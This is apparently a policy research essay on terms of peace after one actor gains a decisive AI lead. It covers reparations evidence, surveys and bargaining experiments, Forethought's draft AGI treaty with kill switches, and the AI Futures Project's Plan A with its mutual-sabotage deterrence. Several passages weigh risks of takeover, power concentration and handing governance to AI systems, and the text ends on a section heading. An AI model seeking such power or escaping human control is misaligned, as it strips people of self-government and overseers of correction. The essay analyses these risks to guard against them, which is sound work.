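Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland have been trying to revive the plan to use Russia's frozen assets for Ukraine (Helme, 2026, *Four EU states revive push to use Russia’s frozen billions for Ukraine*). A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly also wants to use the assets, to pay compensation after two European Court of Human Rights rulings against Russia (PACE, *Russian assets should be used to pay Ukraine potentially ‘billions’ in compensation*). But on 18 November the European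 Commission proposed another ordinary loan, of €45 billion, and the next day Euroclear told the European Parliament that no proposal had yet shown how to both help Ukraine and protect financial stability. The EU's ambassador in Kyiv said that bringing the assets into talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*).

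The legal dispute is mostly about whether the seizure could be undone. States normally may not take one another's central bank reserves. Supporters argue that a state may take countermeasures against a serious wrong, and that a loan leaves Russia's claim to the money intact. Opponents think the loan amounts to confiscation, since hardly anyone expects Russia to pay reparations. Both sides have a point. If outsiders hesitate over money already in their own banks, they would probably have much more trouble collecting from a leading actor that kept its wealth at home.

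### Whether reparations help victims or keep the peace

The best evidence that payments improve lives comes from Colombia. *Reparations as Development?*, by Arlen Guarín, Juliana Londoño-Vélez and Christian Posso, uses government records to compare victims who had been paid with similar victims who were still waiting. Victims who had been paid found better work or started businesses, lived in better conditions and needed less emergency care, and more of their children went on to higher education. Large effects are not surprising, since the largest awards equal more than three years of the minimum wage.

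It is harder to know whether presenting the money as reparation made a difference. A cash grant of the same size, with no mention of the war, might have done as much for people's incomes and health. Nobody has run that comparison on this scale. If such a grant would have done as much, the programme's results support giving money to poor people at least as much as they support compensating victims.

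Small or late payments can disappoint recipients. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission recommended paying victims of apartheid-era abuses around 20,000 rand a year for six years, but in 2003 the government decided on a single payment of 30,000 rand, about a quarter of the recommended total. David Backer's *Watching a Bargain Unravel?* (2010) followed a group of victims in Cape Town and found that their approval of the amnesty for perpetrators fell sharply between 2002–03 and 2008. Disappointment over reparations was probably only one cause, since the government also prosecuted very few of the people refused amnesty.

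Other kinds of post-conflict justice can do harm. Jacobus Cilliers, Oeindrila Dube and Bilal Siddiqi (2016) studied a programme in Sierra Leone in which victims described what had happened to them at village ceremonies and perpetrators asked for forgiveness. The study covered 200 villages, some of which were randomly chosen to receive the programme. People in the chosen villages forgave more and did more for their communities, but they also had more depression, anxiety and trauma, and the effects were still present almost three years later. The ceremonies involved no compensation, so the study can't show what would happen if victims also received money.

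The evidence on renewed war is weaker still. In *Post-Conflict Justice and Sustainable Peace* (2007), Tove Grete Lie, Helga Malmin Binningsbø and Scott Gates compared conflicts since 1946 and found that reparations and truth commissions were associated with longer peace in democracies, but had no significant effect elsewhere. Even the positive result may be largely due to selection, because a government that can afford reparations and dares to admit wrongs is probably already fairly safe. Case histories are also inconclusive. Iraq has not attacked Kuwait again, but an American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein in 2003, so there is little reason to credit the reparations.

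The main reasons to pay victims after an AI transition are therefore that they are owed the money and that it helps people who need it. There is little basis for promising a leading actor that reparations would make a settlement stable.

### Damage from sabotage or attack

Of the losses an AI transition could cause, damage from an attack is the easiest to fit into a reparations programme. If the leader wrecks a rival's data centre without a just cause, the wrong is the attack, and the payer is the government or company that ordered it. The claimants are the data centre's owner, anyone hurt and perhaps the hospitals that lost service.

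An AI system might also cause the damage without being ordered to. The 1972 Space Liability Convention offers a model, because it makes a launching state liable for damage on the ground whether or not it was careless. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid 3 million. A similar rule would make whoever ran the AI system pay, without anyone having to prove what its developers could have foreseen.

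The amount would be harder to agree on. Suppose the data centre cost $40 billion and the rival lost $10 billion in sales. On ordinary principles, the rival could claim $50 billion. Even if the attack also took away an even chance of controlling most of the world's economy, the rival could not claim for that, because it had no right to such control. A third country could not easily claim for losing the cheaper AI services the rival would have sold it, because that loss resembles the embargo losses that the commission for Kuwait rejected. If that country should still get something, it would be as benefit-sharing, because the gains are enormous and it has a fair claim to part of them.

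A bill of $50 billion would also do little to deter an actor that expected to gain trillions.

### Risk that nobody agreed to

Suppose a laboratory trains a system that it believes has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and no disaster follows. The laboratory may still have wronged people by exposing them to the danger without asking them. Everyone alive would be a claimant, and the payers would include the laboratory, any government that approved the project, and rivals that took similar risks and happened to lose.

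Philosophers disagree about whether a risk harms anyone if it never materialises. Claire Finkelstein has argued that it does, and Stephen Perry that it doesn't. Most courts require actual damage before they award compensation. But imposing a risk can wrong people without harming them, as when a drunk driver gets home without hitting anyone, and that wrong seems enough to justify at least a fine or an apology.

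A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Compensating for them at $1 million per life, well below the figure that American regulators use, would cost $80 trillion, or about two-thirds of the world's yearly output. Only a leading actor that had already transformed the economy could pay that much. Since nearly everyone faced the same danger, nearly everyone would get the same $10,000, so a universal payment would achieve the same result without a claims process.

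Collecting earlier is more promising. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) proposes extra damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe too large to insure against. Courts could order these damages while they still have power over the developer.

### Work used as training data

Authors and artists have a claim if a company copied their work unlawfully to train its models. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use under American copyright law but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, so a company that had bought every copy might have owed nothing.

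The law could be too narrow here, because someone whose writing helped to build a system that now replaces them may reasonably feel exploited even if the copying was legal. A fund could pay people in proportion to what they contributed. If it paid out $10 billion a year and the training data contained ten trillion words, someone who had posted 100,000 words online would get $100 a year, and a farmer who had never posted anything would get nothing.

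Many people who find that result unfair think AI draws on a culture everyone inherited, including those who never wrote any of it down. That may be a good reason to share the proceeds widely, but it gives farmers as strong a claim as novelists and doesn't show that particular writers were wronged.

### Lost livelihoods

Losing a job to AI could be the most common loss, but it is usually the weakest claim for reparation. The law has long been against it. In 1410, two schoolmasters in Gloucester complained to an English court that a rival had opened a school and forced them to cut their fees. The court accepted that they had lost money but held that the rival had not wronged them. Similarly, a translator whose clients switch to an AI system is an obvious claimant with a real loss, but there is no wrongdoer who ought to pay for it.

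The exceptions are cases where the worker can point to another wrong. An employer may have broken a contract or a pension promise, or a company may have trained its system on pirated copies of the translator's own translations. Workers would also have a claim if an unlawful attack ruined their country's businesses.

Governments can help people who have lost their jobs without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. From 1962 the United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance, which funded retraining and income support for workers who could show that imports were an important cause of their job loss. Showing this for AI would be harder, because an office might close after a recession, a merger and a new AI system in the same year. If AI replaced most workers, paying everyone would be simpler and probably fairer. But workers would have less security than if they were owed compensation, because a legislature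 can end a benefit much more easily than it can cancel a debt. Congress, for example, let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in 2022.

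## Surveys and experiments on the peace terms people accept

A settlement can deliver every promised payment and still break down because people living under it think its terms are unfair. Researchers have looked for this effect in records of past negotiations, in surveys that ask people to choose between possible deals, and in laboratory games played for money. These studies provide evidence about whether people accept terms, not whether the terms are legitimate. Acceptance still matters to any leading actor that would rather not rule by force.

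### Fair talks and equal terms

Druckman and Albin (2011), in *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, studied 16 agreements to end civil wars, signed between 1979 and 1996. Coders scored four principles from 0 to 2 by how central they were to each agreement: equality, proportionality (shares that reflect a relevant difference, such as a group's size), compensation for past losses, and need. Mozambique's 1992 agreement had the highest total, 4.5 out of 8, and one of Angola's two agreements scored zero. A second coder's totals correlated strongly with the first's (0.87). Druckman and Albin then compared the scores with an earlier study's ratings of whether each agreement had failed, partly succeeded or succeeded.

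The total justice score had a correlation of 0.56 with success. Equality alone had a correlation of 0.76, and none of the other three principles exceeded 0.16. Agreements failed more often in difficult conditions, such as a war with many armed groups or hostile neighbours, but allowing for these conditions lowered the figure for equality only to 0.63.

Two coding decisions by Druckman and Albin raised the correlation for the total justice score. They dropped Rwanda, whose agreement had a high justice score and ended in genocide, because the president had signed under coercion. They also downgraded El Salvador, whose agreement had a fairly low justice score, from success to partial success. Without these two changes, their published figures give a correlation of about 0.40 instead of 0.56, and a correlation of 0.40 could easily arise by chance in 16 cases. The correlation for equality hardly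 changes, at about 0.73. The evidence for equal terms is therefore much stronger than the evidence for justice in general.

Dropping Rwanda also hides evidence about imposed settlements. Zimbabwe stayed in the sample, although British mediators had threatened to recognise the existing government if the rebels refused to sign. Its agreement was among the most equal and counted as a success. Equal terms can apparently last even when a powerful outsider has pushed them through, but two cases as different as Rwanda and Zimbabwe aren't enough to establish when they do.

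Albin and Druckman (2012), in *Equality Matters*, examined the talks that produced these agreements. Coders read accounts of each negotiation and judged how open it was, whether the relevant groups took part, whether the parties were treated fairly and whether they agreed freely. Fairer talks correlated with more durable agreements (0.58), but the correlation fell to 0.24 once the analysis controlled for how equal the terms were. Fair procedure therefore seems to help mainly by leading to equal terms. However, people who know that a peace collapsed may remember the talks as less fair than they seemed at the time.

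Agreements did well if they promised equal treatment for all groups or equal shares of political power, but equal military measures, such as both sides disarming at the same rate, had no such advantage. An AI treaty that made two countries shut down the same number of data centres would be closer to the military measures.

Wagner and Druckman's *Drivers of Durable Peace* (2016) rated countries' progress on reconciliation, security, government and the economy in the eight years after each of the same 16 agreements. The overall index excluded the economic ratings because they were unrelated to the others. Countries whose agreements had held scored much better on the other three measures. The correlation between equal terms and the index was only 0.45, too weak to be reliable in so small a sample, but equal terms seemed to help indirectly by keeping the agreement in force.

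A larger study, *Justice Matters* (Druckman and Wagner, 2019), covered fifty agreements from 1957 to 2008. It found a sequence in which fair talks were followed by fair terms, then by agreements that held, and finally by lasting peace. Fifty cases are a better basis than 16, but the study shares the selection problem of other studies of settlement terms, because parties who already mean to keep the peace will find it easier to treat each other fairly.

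### What Colombians wanted from a peace deal

Political scientists often use conjoint experiments to study what peace terms ordinary people would accept, since negotiators' texts don't show this. A computer picks the features of two packages at random, and each respondent chooses between them. If people choose packages with an amnesty 42% of the time and those without one 58% of the time, the amnesty itself lowers support by about 16 percentage points, because everything else varies at random.

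Tellez (2019), in *Peace agreement design and public support for peace*, ran such experiments while the Colombian government was making peace with the FARC guerrillas. Tellez found that people judged agreements mainly by their provisions for punishing or sparing FARC fighters. These provisions sharply divided city voters, while people in the countryside cared more than others about material benefits. Carlin, Love and colleagues combined a national survey with two online experiments and found that letting former rebels into politics reduced support for a deal at least as much as its provisions on justice for past crimes did.

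*Worlds Apart* reports that Colombians in conflict zones supported the peace process more than Colombians elsewhere did, and were more willing to grant armed groups political concessions.

These results suggest that even if a leading actor had the means to offer a generous settlement, its voters might object to giving a disliked rival any say over AI, however much the voters themselves stood to gain.

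Colombia also shows the risk of relying on the approval people express in polls. Polls before the October 2016 referendum put "yes" well ahead, but "no" won by less than half a percentage point on turnout below 40%. Congress approved a revised agreement eight weeks later without another referendum.

### What Ukrainians refuse to concede

In July 2022, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon asked 1,160 Ukrainians to choose between strategies for the war (*At any cost*, 2024). The strategies differed in how much territory Ukraine would give up, how independent it would be afterwards, how many soldiers and civilians would die, and how likely a Russian nuclear strike was. Respondents rejected political and territorial concessions no matter how many people would die.

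They repeated the experiment in the winter of 2024–25 with 2,580 people, interviewed in person in the parts of Ukraine that Russia did not occupy. The results appeared in January 2026 as *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*

| | July 2022 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ceding Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | −20 points | −12 points |
| Effect of a Russian-controlled government | −36 points | About −31 points |
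| Rejected a Russian-controlled government when they could | 79% | 76–77% |
| Chose to keep all territory when neither option meant Russian control | 72% | 65% |

Opposition to giving up land weakened noticeably over two and a half years of war, but opposition to Russian control barely changed. Half of the later respondents saw much higher death tolls and nuclear risks, with up to 160,000 military deaths in a year instead of 24,000 in three months, and up to a 45% chance of a nuclear strike instead of 15%. Tripling the highest nuclear risk reduced support by only about 4 more points, and the higher military death tolls made no detectable difference.

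Respondents chose the less harmful of two strategies when both led to the same political and territorial outcome. When the outcomes differed, none of the harms changed support by as much as 6 points. This is good evidence that respondents put independence first and lives second.

The result for the higher death tolls is less convincing. Both versions of the survey described the tolls as about half, the same as, or twice the number from an earlier period, and they differed only in which period they used. Respondents may have reacted to "twice as many" without thinking much about what the total meant.

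Dill and colleagues also found that the people most affected by the war were less opposed to concessions, as in Colombia. Outsiders who were not risking their lives often agreed with the majority in Ukraine. Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner's *Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression* reports survey experiments with 10,011 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. Support for Ukraine's sovereignty was strong in all five countries.

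If people elsewhere felt the same way, a leading actor could not expect to win acceptance of foreign control by offering higher incomes or better medicine. But respondents risked nothing by choosing a strategy on a tablet, and Ukrainians answered while their army still held most of the country. They might answer differently if resistance had no chance of success, which is the situation a decisive strategic advantage would create.

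### Games with and without a veto

Experiments with real money show whether people will pay to refuse an unequal deal. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982, one player proposes how to split a sum, say $10. The other player can accept the split or refuse it and leave both with nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept an offer of one cent.

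Real players often refuse low offers. Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen (2004) combined 75 results in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected about one offer in six. In many experiments, about half of responders turned down offers below 20%.

Proposers can therefore earn more by offering more. If half of responders would refuse $2, a proposer who offers $2 keeps $8 half the time, or $4 on average. If 95% would accept $4, a proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 95% of the time, or $5.70 on average.

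In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other cannot veto the split. In *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011), Christoph Engel found that dictators gave away about 28% on average, but more than a third gave nothing and only about one in six split the money equally.

A race between two AI powers that could still hurt each other resembles the ultimatum game, because refusing a deal would hurt both. If one side gains a decisive strategic advantage, it becomes the dictator game, because the leader can impose its preferred division without anyone's agreement. In an intermediate case, the loser's refusal could destroy only $5 of the leader's $100, for instance through sabotage or strikes, so a selfish leader would have no reason to offer more than $5.

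The 28% average may overstate how much the winner of an AI race would share, because it comes mostly from students dividing money that an experimenter had just handed them. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren (2002) had dictators earn the money by answering test questions. When nobody could find out what these dictators gave, about 95% kept everything. The winner would probably feel that it had earned its lead. It would not be anonymous, but it might not need to care what others thought.

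Most of these games are also played for a few dollars. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen, Seda Ertaç and colleagues had villagers in north-east India play for up to 20,000 rupees, many months' wages. At those stakes, hardly anyone refused even a very unequal offer. If the leader offered a poor country 1% of an enormous fortune, the country might likewise accept, however unfair the offer seemed.

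That seems to conflict with the Ukrainian results, where people stood firm at far higher stakes, probably because they were not being asked to give up money. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested this with Israeli settlers and Palestinians in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007). People who regarded land or the right of return as sacred became angrier and more supportive of violence when money was added to a proposed compromise. They objected less if the other side also gave up something it held sacred, even though they gained nothing material from it. On this evidence, people might accept a small share of AI income but not a payment for giving up self-government.

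A dictator game can't measure whether people accept an offer, because the recipient has no way to refuse it. Similarly, if a population had lost any means of resisting a leading actor, an observer could learn almost nothing from its silence about what it thought of the terms.

### Whom people trust with advanced AI

Pollsters can ask people about AI directly, though the answers depend a good deal on the question. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various organisations to develop AI "in the best interests of the public". About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers and in the US military, the two most trusted groups. Around four in ten had no confidence in Facebook. These answers predate ChatGPT and may no longer hold.

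In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate the use of AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The two countries most likely to gain a decisive lead in AI were trusted less than the European Union, which is not close to one. But regulating AI products is a much smaller power than controlling a superintelligence, and people might not trust anyone with the latter.

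In autumn 2025, a survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI on certain conditions with people who would always oppose it, and it doesn't show who they think should be in charge if the conditions were met.

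Experts also worry about concentrated power. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The specialists put power centralisation among the five most severe of 24 risks. Even with practical safeguards, they thought it had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. They gave the main responsibility for addressing AI risks to developers and to governments and other regulators, and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. The question was who can and should reduce the risks, not who should hold power, but the groups they gave the most responsibility include those most likely to end up with too much power.

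In 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University asked Americans whether they supported a universal basic income to help people who lost their jobs to AI, and 48% did. Among these supporters, 80% wanted companies that profited from AI to pay higher taxes to fund it, but fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves. The question covered only displaced American workers, so it does not measure how much of the gains from AI Americans would share with people in other countries.

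## Proposals for who should govern after an AI lead becomes decisive

Surveys can show which institutions people trust with AI, but not how those institutions should share power if one of them gains a decisive lead. A few researchers and companies have proposed answers, all untried, which range from a coalition of democracies to letting AI systems govern.

### What writing a plan down can test

One way to test a policy is for its supporters to write a detailed and plausible story in which it succeeds, which the AI Futures Project calls "scenario scrutiny". Supporters of a plan for an international body to oversee the most powerful AI, for example, would have to describe what happens when inspectors report a violation and two member governments disagree about what it means. If they get stuck, or can only finish the story by adding something unpleasant, they have found a weakness in the policy.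 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's authors, told Lawfare that many plans fail under this much scrutiny.

The method is good at finding contradictions in a plan and decisions that nobody is responsible for making. It can't show how likely the plan is to work, because the writer controls every character and can have China agree. If a plan has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have, the whole plan has about an 11% chance of working, even though each chapter would look plausible on its own.

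Detail can also make readers too confident. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America.

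### A coalition of democracies

Forethought's note on AGI and world government recommends terms for the first AGI project, in case that project ends up governing the world.

| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| Government-led, not private | Nobody designed company boards to hold political power, and a chief executive could outwit or ignore one |
| Several governments | If one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it |
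| Democracies only | The United States would probably reject a global democracy |
| Interim | People will design better institutions later, with AI's help |
| Fixed, weighted votes | No country can gain votes by growing its population, and small countries don't get outsized power |
| Benefits and assurances for outsiders | Excluded countries might otherwise steal the models, take risks with safety or attack |

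The note calls these conclusions "weakly held". It argues only that the prospect of a world government makes each term more desirable, not that the terms are best overall.

Restricting membership to democracies is the most controversial term. Forethought worries that pressing for a global democracy could lead the United States to go ahead alone. It also notes that moving from one ruler to 100 million voters increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. This is a good argument that avoiding a dictator matters most, but it doesn't adequately answer someone in Lagos who would have no vote, because her claim to one is just as strong when billions of others are also excluded.

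Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. But people who want a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one, so the survey is weak evidence about how they would vote in a global assembly.

Under the voting rule, a country could gain votes by growing its population, a problem that Forethought acknowledges but does not solve. After AGI, populations could grow very fast, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robot carers. Suppose a country of 300 million people runs the project with a country of 100 million. With one vote per person, the larger country has 75% of the votes. If the smaller country doubled its population every year, it would have 400 million people and 57% of the votes after two years.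 To keep its majority, the larger country would have to grow its population too.

Fixing the votes at 75 and 25 removes the incentive. But if the smaller country slowly grew to 900 million people for ordinary reasons, each of its citizens would have one-ninth the voting power of a citizen of the other country. As a compromise, the members could update the weights but count at most 1% population growth a year. The smaller country would then need about 110 years to triple its counted population, which is too slow to be much use for seizing power. The members would still have to agree on whether a digital citizen counts as a person.

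Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the terms in a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. India, the largest democracy, would not be a founder. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Other governments and companies could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models.

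Votes are proportional to shares, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second requirement would probably matter more. Companies cannot vote, and if only the founders' shares carried votes, the United States would have 78% of them, enough to reach two-thirds alone. But it would still need the agreement of five other founders, so any four could block it. The United States could ignore their refusal if it were able to seize the data centres, so the draft gives every founder access to a kill switch.

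Forethought concedes that this membership is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control. Countries that stop training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a promise that it won't violate their sovereignty, and the right to trade in AI products. Countries that refuse would lose that trade, so a poor country's agreement would be weak evidence that it thought the terms were fair.

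The model for all this is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that in the early 1960s the United States had the money and technology to build the network alone, but wanted to win over other countries in its contest with the Soviet Union. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

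Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% of the votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever.

The interim agreements obliged the United States to open talks on permanent terms. The talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the system away from an American company. In this case, a dominant country gave up its majority more or less on schedule.

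The United States did not have to give up much, however. Armed forces had their own satellites, and the United States needed some cooperation anyway because the system required ground stations in other countries. The draft AGI treaty would require permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then the United States might control something far more valuable than a telephone network and might not need partners.

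### Keeping everyone below a decisive lead

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, the proposal at the centre of *AI 2040*. The plan aims to prevent anyone from getting far enough ahead to dictate terms. The group recommends it and tries to predict what would follow from adopting it, but does not predict that anyone will. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by one of the contributors, the United States makes only good decisions in the scenario, but other countries have to behave believably.

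In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. They move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and they make all AI research public, so dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Both governments then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and spend several years using them to work out how to build superintelligence safely. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

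The plan accounts for some cheating. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

Under Plan A, the United States and China deter open cheating by making their own data centres easy for each other to destroy. The American ones are in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips stop working unless China keeps sending coded messages. The Chinese ones are in Canada on the same terms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described an earlier form of this deterrence, in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Plan A would have both sides agree to this vulnerability in advance.

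The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how each country could punish the other but not how they would settle a dispute. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning after release, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other before eventually agreeing on a ban. The critic thinks neither government would put its economy at the other's mercy if its only protection were a phone call. A co-author of the plan replied that the AI Futures Project had debated how much structure to add, would accept a better design, and still considered the plan much better than no deal.

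That reply is reasonable as a comparison with the present. But a settlement consists mostly of rules about who decides, and the plan has none here. Scenario scrutiny worked well in this case, because the gap became obvious only when somebody had to write the phone call.

A different criticism concerns what happens if the deal fails. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the number of chips keeps growing while software progress is paused. Computing power rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The winner could gain a decisive advantage before anyone else had begun to organize a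 response.

Forethought also doubts that either side would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works if each country is afraid to strike, but Plan A needs a country to strike when the other cheats, knowing it will lose its own data centres in return. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between certain economic ruin and a race it might still win. Forethought suggests holding back the chips and letting software improve slowly instead, which would leave less for a country that cheated to exploit. It is still broadly sympathetic to Plan A and unsure which version is safer.

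Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that exposed data centres could tempt a country to strike first during a false alarm, and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own governments. Most other countries would have little more say. In the Astral Codex Ten post, they join in return for a share of the benefits, as observers who "sort-of-but-not-really" vote.

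China has a reason to sign a deal only if it expects to lose the race, and *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that an American lead of perhaps eight months would convince China that it will lose. The author who replied to this criticism agreed that it would undermine the argument if China remained unconvinced, but thought the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

They also disagreed about privacy. If inspectors can see what nearly every chip is doing, governments could read most of what people ask AI systems. The plan guarantees privacy for the equivalent of 100,000 high-end chips, while allowing up to 100 billion to run without that guarantee. The author replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives and that the plan could work with far more private use. But the two governments would have to choose that version, and a commenter on the essay observed that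 whoever carries out a plan can usually carry out a slightly different one that gives them more power.

### A trusted winner that shares

Promises to win the AI race and then share the benefits are more common than open calls for one company or country to dominate the world, which few people make. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to using any influence it gains over AGI "for the benefit of all". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan quotes President Trump's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and offers to export American AI to allies.

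The case for this approach is that somebody may win anyway, and it would be better if the winner had decent values. A leader that nobody could overtake could also slow down for safety. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of the top laboratories see themselves as the lesser evil and expect to use their power responsibly. It agrees that people should usually choose the lesser evil, but does not want to advocate a strategy with such a high risk of extinction or dictatorship.

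The main objection is the commitment problem, because nothing would bind the winner to give power back afterwards. Forethought writes that whether to do so "would be the project's choice".

OpenAI has already changed one of its promises under much weaker temptation than a decisive AI lead would create. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment and promised everything above that to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it removed the caps and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%, with a right to more shares if the company's value rose enough. The caps were meant for the case in which AGI made the company extraordinarily rich. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were able to demand conditions before the change went ahead, but they would have much less influence over a company with a decisive advantage.

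Even a sincere offer may fail. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two countries never agreed on the order, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### Passing authority to AI systems

Plan A ends with a limited transfer of power to AI. Around 2040, once people are very sure that AI systems share their goals, the systems get the final say over a few matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected or party leaders still make policy. The Astral Codex Ten post explains that if a president attempted a coup, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse to help. This would remove one of the main dangers of a settlement, that a human leader breaks it. But the AI would need to know what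 counts as a coup. If a president postponed an election because of a war, and the courts were divided, the AI's view of constitutional law could decide who governed.

In autumn 2026 a public argument began over whether people should hand over much more than this. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that AI would take over the direction of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people agreed because they thought this was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a similar view from an employee of a big laboratory, who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but thought it was better than everyone dying.

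In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited public statements by Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said there would be many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

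Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He took a more mixed view of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

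The rivals' statements were quite similar to his. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

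No leader of the three companies publicly defended a handover of government, but observers disagree about how much that means. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and clearer statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer support for a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public remarks, but argues that the only stable alternative any laboratory has to a handover is not building superintelligence.

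Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but some of the most important decisions involve both. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a possible economy in which AI systems decide what to reward in people and distribute resources accordingly, perhaps using values derived from humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do, so if AI systems did it, a society could still hold elections but leave its parliament with little to decide.

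### Contract and property rights as a term of peace

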